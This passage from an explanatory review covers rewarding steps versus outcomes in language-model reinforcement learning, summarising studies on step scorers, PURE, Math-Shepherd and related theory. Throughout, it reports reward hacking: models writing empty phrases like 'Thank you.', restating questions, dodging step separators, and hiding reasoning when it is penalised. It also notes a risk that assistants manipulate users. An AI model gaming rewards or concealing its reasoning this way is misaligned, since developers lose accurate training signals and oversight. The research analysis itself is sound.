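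*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses filler more directly. In one of its programming examples, an informed copy of the model rewarded "To solve this problem efficiently" as strongly as the choice of algorithm. To correct this, the method also computes each token's probability with the same response and feedback but an unrelated problem. A token that is still likely is probably generic. The method subtracts a tenth of the token's log-probability under the unrelated problem from its reward, so a filler word with a probability of 90% gains 0.01, while a specific word with a probability of 1% gains 0.46.

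Compared with uncorrected self-distillation, the correction raised average accuracy across five science and tool-use benchmarks from 66.0% to 67.0% for one model and from 63.8% to 68.2% for another. It added about 1% to the training time in a test on programming problems, but a stronger correction reduced accuracy there. Generic text can also be useful. "Let me check that" fits almost any problem, so the correction would penalize it even when a real check follows.

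## Rewarding the process instead of the outcome

Most of the methods so far start from a verdict on the final result and then decide how much of it each token gets. A developer can also judge the steps themselves. People often treat this as the same thing as finer credit, but what a scorer judges and how finely it spreads the judgement are separate choices:

| | One score for the whole response | Separate scores for its parts |
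| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges the result | A program checks for 408, and GRPO gives every token the same credit | Sampled continuations show how much each step changed the chance of reaching 408 |
| Judges the steps | A grading model reads the working and passes it only if every step is right | A scorer marks each step, and training places a reward at the end of each one |

The rows differ when a model makes errors that cancel out. For example, a model computing 17 × 24 might write "17 × 20 = 350", then "17 × 4 = 58", and add them to get 408, which is correct. The answer checker gives this full marks. Scoring each step by sampled continuations would penalize the first error but reward the second, because it brings the answer back to 408. Only the methods in the bottom row would mark both steps as wrong.

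"Outcome supervision" usually refers to the top left cell and "process supervision" to the bottom right, so comparing them changes two things at once.

### The first comparison

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on grade-school math problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the reasoning contained a wrong step. For the second measure, human raters checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers per model.

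One version of the model learned almost entirely from final answers. It wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. Another version imitated solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because people supply every step. With a majority vote over 96 attempts, the two versions got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But the first more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning, in one case by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". Its reasoning was faulty in 19.8% of its right answers, compared with 11.4% for the second.

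These two versions also differ in whose solutions they copied. A closer comparison starts both models from the same imitation training and changes the scorer. One scorer learned from final answers, so every step of a solution had the same label. The other learned from people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Each model then generated 96 candidates and learned to imitate the one with the highest score. The candidates were whole solutions for the first scorer and single steps for the second.

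| Further training after imitation | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On solutions with the right answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| With the scorer trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| With the scorer trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the scorer also chose among the final 96 attempts, and that selection accounts for most of the improvement. Letting the answer-trained scorer choose, without any further training, gave 14.8% and 4.4%.

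The human step labels made no visible difference here, though raters disagreed often enough that the estimates of faulty reasoning in the last two rows could be anywhere from near zero to about 7%. A good explanation for the similarity is that the answer-trained scorer learned to approximate the human step labels. Its predictions matched those labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer.

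They warn that this may not carry over to other tasks. In mathematics, wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, so judging the result comes close to judging the steps. But an assistant trained for user satisfaction might earn more reward by manipulating its users. They advise rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and rewarding the process otherwise. Chip design, for example, has such measures, including power use and area, and judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

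### Human labels for every step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using harder problems and far more labels. People marked steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, neutral or negative, giving about 800,000 labels. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels.

A step scorer of this kind reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step and outputs the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to compare whole solutions. A solution whose three steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.6 gets a score of 0.56.

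"Let's Verify Step by Step" used a scorer trained on individual steps to choose among finished solutions, but not for reinforcement learning. Given 1,860 attempts per problem, the scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers.

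The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so part of that gap could come from the data. In a smaller experiment, the large step scorer took the place of the human labellers. The researchers trained small scorers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

1. whether the final answer was right
2. whether every step was right, as a single verdict on the solution
3. whether each step was right, up to the first mistake

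Going from the first kind to the second changes what the labels judge, while going from the second to the third only makes them finer. The experiment therefore separates two choices that most comparisons change together, and each change produced a better scorer.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit of finer labels to credit assignment. A scorer that learns only that a solution failed has to infer where it went wrong, whereas step labels mark the error's location. This is good evidence about how to train a scorer, but it doesn't show whether the language model also needs a separate reward for each step.

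### Labels from sampled continuations

Having people label each step is expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled steps automatically by having a model finish the solution eight times from the end of each step. A step was labeled 1, for good, if at least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The label could instead be the share of continuations that did, so two successes would give 0.25 rather than 1. The researchers trained their scorer with the first rule, which fitted more easily into ordinary language-model training.

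They then used the scorer for reinforcement learning, with PPO and a reward at the end of each step. For comparison, they ran PPO with a scorer that gave one reward for the solution. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model and problems | Before | One reward per solution | One reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B, grade-school | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, competition | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
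| Mistral-7B, grade-school | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, competition | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards scored higher in every comparison, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the labels come entirely from final answers, so the method belongs in the top row of the first table, despite its name. The result supports assigning credit more finely, but it is little evidence about the effect of judging the reasoning itself.

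The labelling rule is also lenient. A step that leaves the model a 10% chance of success still has a 57% chance of counting as good, since 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. A step that leaves it a 50% chance almost always counts as good. On problems the model can often solve, a sentence that adds nothing will therefore usually get the same label as the decisive calculation.

### When extra steps pay

A step normally gets credit for all the rewards from that point onward, so if the scorer gives positive rewards to acceptable steps, a model can raise its total by writing more of them.

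In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues trained a step scorer on OpenAI's human labels and used it to train Qwen models. In one example from training, the scorer gave high scores to steps that discussed the problem and low scores to mistaken calculations, so summing the scores reinforced the discussion and discouraged the attempt at a solution. In response to a trigonometry problem, one model listed seven things one could do but calculated nothing. Training with summed rewards collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

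Their remedy, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. Here is how it treats a wrong solution to 17 × 24, with made-up scores and no baseline:

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Worst-step credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We need to multiply 17 by 24." | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| "Let's split 24 into 20 and 4." | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
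| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78." | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| "340 + 78 = 418." | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With summing, the first two steps get positive credit even though the answer is wrong. Adding "Let's think about this carefully" as an opening step, with a score of 0.9, would raise the solution's total from 1.3 to 2.2 but leave its worst-step value at −0.6.

To implement this, the software rescales the scores and then sums them as usual:

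$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The main experiments use T = 0.1, which gives the worst step in the example more than 99.9% of the weight. The sums are therefore almost equal to those in the last column.

The rule depends on the scorer giving bad steps negative scores. Otherwise, after a step that scores 0.7, a weaker step that scores 0.3 would get a credit of 0.3, while an excellent step that scores 0.9 would get no credit.

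Cheng and colleagues compared worst-step credit with ordinary answer checking, and with a mixture in which the checker had answers for a tenth of the problems. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before | Answer checker | Step scorer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
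| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with a step scorer needed only about 30% as many updates to match the answer checker's accuracy on one benchmark. The mixture's average of 53.3% overstates its advantage, which comes mostly from a single contest of 40 problems where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45% and 46%.

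The scores also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect that training on the step scorer alone eventually failed in every run. In one run, the step scores kept climbing after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The models ended up replying "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so it judges each step without using the text that comes after it. "Thank you" contains no error, so it can score well even if no solution follows. Adding the answer checker for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

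A different failure came from the baseline, one version of which penalised responses with many steps. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that the software used to separate steps, and wrote its entire solution as a single step.

### DeepSeek's objections and the return to step scorers

DeepSeek tried step scorers while developing R1 and, as Cheng and colleagues note, listed them as an unsuccessful attempt. It gave three reasons in its 2025 report on R1. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, models learn to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still considered step scorers good at choosing among finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

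The PURE experiments support the third objection, and work from 2026 mostly tries to limit the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step scorers as the main reward and uses a verifier to control their feedback. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with programs that check whether each operation meets its declared requirements. This removes the need for step labels but works only where someone can write such requirements. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for models that look up documents. The scorer checks whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it.

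Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, keep GRPO's credit for the final answer and add a step score to it. They also estimate how much each token influences its step's score, by approximating what would happen if a meaningless padding token took its place. With the default settings, a token's credit is

$$A + s\,(1 + 0.5\,w)$$

where A is the GRPO credit, s is the step's score and w is the token's share of the influence within the step. In a failed answer with A = −1, a correct equation that scores 0.8 would get about −0.2 per token, and an arithmetic slip that scores −0.8 would get about −1.8. Response-level credit would give both −1. Each token gets only its own step's score, so earlier steps can't collect rewards from later ones.

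This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 26.4% to 35.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GRPO had no step scorer in this comparison, so the gain may come more from what the scorer had learned elsewhere than from the division of credit among tokens. That division is mild, so a useless phrase inside a good step keeps nearly all of its credit. In a step that scores 0.8, for example, a token with a fifth of the influence gets 0.88 from the step and one with no influence gets 0.8.

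Even accurate step scores wouldn't measure how much each step contributed to the reward, since a correct step may have contributed nothing. Zhang classifies step scorers as proxies until someone has checked them against sampled continuations or other interventions.

### Is it harder to learn from outcomes alone?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total scores needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This means the factor may grow like the square or cube of the number of steps, but not exponentially.

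Their argument starts with a fixed collection of recorded runs, each with only a total score. Step rewards exist, but nobody has recorded them, and the total is their sum. The learner picks the step-reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals, fills in the missing rewards and then uses any method that needs them. The fitted rewards misjudge the value of a new policy by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

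Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy makes a given choice in a given state than the policy that produced the data. The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

It is surprising that this works, because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within each recorded run but add up in a new one. The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. Many different runs pass through such a state, so if the errors before it varied a lot from run to run, they couldn't keep cancelling the errors after it.

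A difference "up to polynomial factors" can still be large. Keeping the same guarantee for runs twice as long takes eight times as much data.

Coverage is a bigger difficulty for language models. Different chess games can reach the same position, so old games are informative about new ones. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so two responses can never reach the same state after they diverge. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, it produces that sequence about a million times as often. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. The comparison still holds because the standard guarantees for step rewards depend on the same measure, but both guarantees may have no practical use. They also leave training on freshly generated responses, as in GRPO, to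 future work.

The theorem is about whether rewards are given for each step or once per response, and doesn't address what the rewards are based on. An answer checker gives a score of 1 to a response that reaches 408 through two errors, so no number of such scores would show that a developer wanted correct steps. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that training on final answers left more faulty reasoning.

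Jia and colleagues also prove a second theorem, which is more useful for designing step rewards. It states that rewarding each step by its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds because the advantages along a new policy's runs add up, on average, to the new policy's expected score minus the fixed policy's. Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it can instead favour a policy that loses at least a third of the possible reward.

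The models that Setlur and colleagues rewarded this way ended up only rephrasing the question. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem, it gains another 0.9 from each restatement, so three restatements are worth 2.7.

### Would a step scorer reward "let me verify"?

If "let me verify" forms a step of its own, it contains no mistake, so a scorer trained to detect mistakes should rate it highly. How much the phrase then gains depends on what training does with the score. If the scorer gives it 0.98:

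| How training uses the step scores | Effect of adding the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| Multiplies them into one score | The score falls by 2% |
| Adds them up | The total rises by 0.98 |
| Takes the worst one | No change, unless the phrase is the worst step |
| Rewards the change in the chance of success | No gain, unless a real check becomes more likely |

Labelling rules affect how much reward the phrase earns. Under OpenAI's rules, a reasonable and correct step was positive if it made progress and neutral if it didn't. Early in the project, labellers often had to follow solutions through long runs of neutral steps that seemed sensible but made little progress. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive because this worked slightly better for choosing solutions (78.2% against 77.4%). Doing so would be riskier in reinforcement learning with summed rewards, where each neutral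 step would add as much reward as a step that made progress.

*VersaPRM* (2025) uses a separate "OK" label for steps that are correct but unnecessary, such as "Good job!" A developer can use this label to give such steps no reward, but then a phrase that leads to a real check would also get no credit.

None of these experiments measured how often "let me verify" appeared. The closest evidence is that Cheng and colleagues' models learned to write "Thank you.", which shows that a step scorer can reinforce an empty phrase when nothing checks the result. Their scorer also did not prevent repetition. When they doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. The human labels marked whether steps were correct, but not whether they repeated earlier ones.

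Penalising the phrase directly is also risky. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that a penalty on written reasoning can change what a model mentions more than what it does. A model could stop announcing its checks but go on repeating them, or keep the useful ones and hide them from the reader. Training can instead give the announcement no reward of its own and credit a check only when it improves the chance of a correct answer. This neither rewards the phrase nor teaches the model to conceal it.
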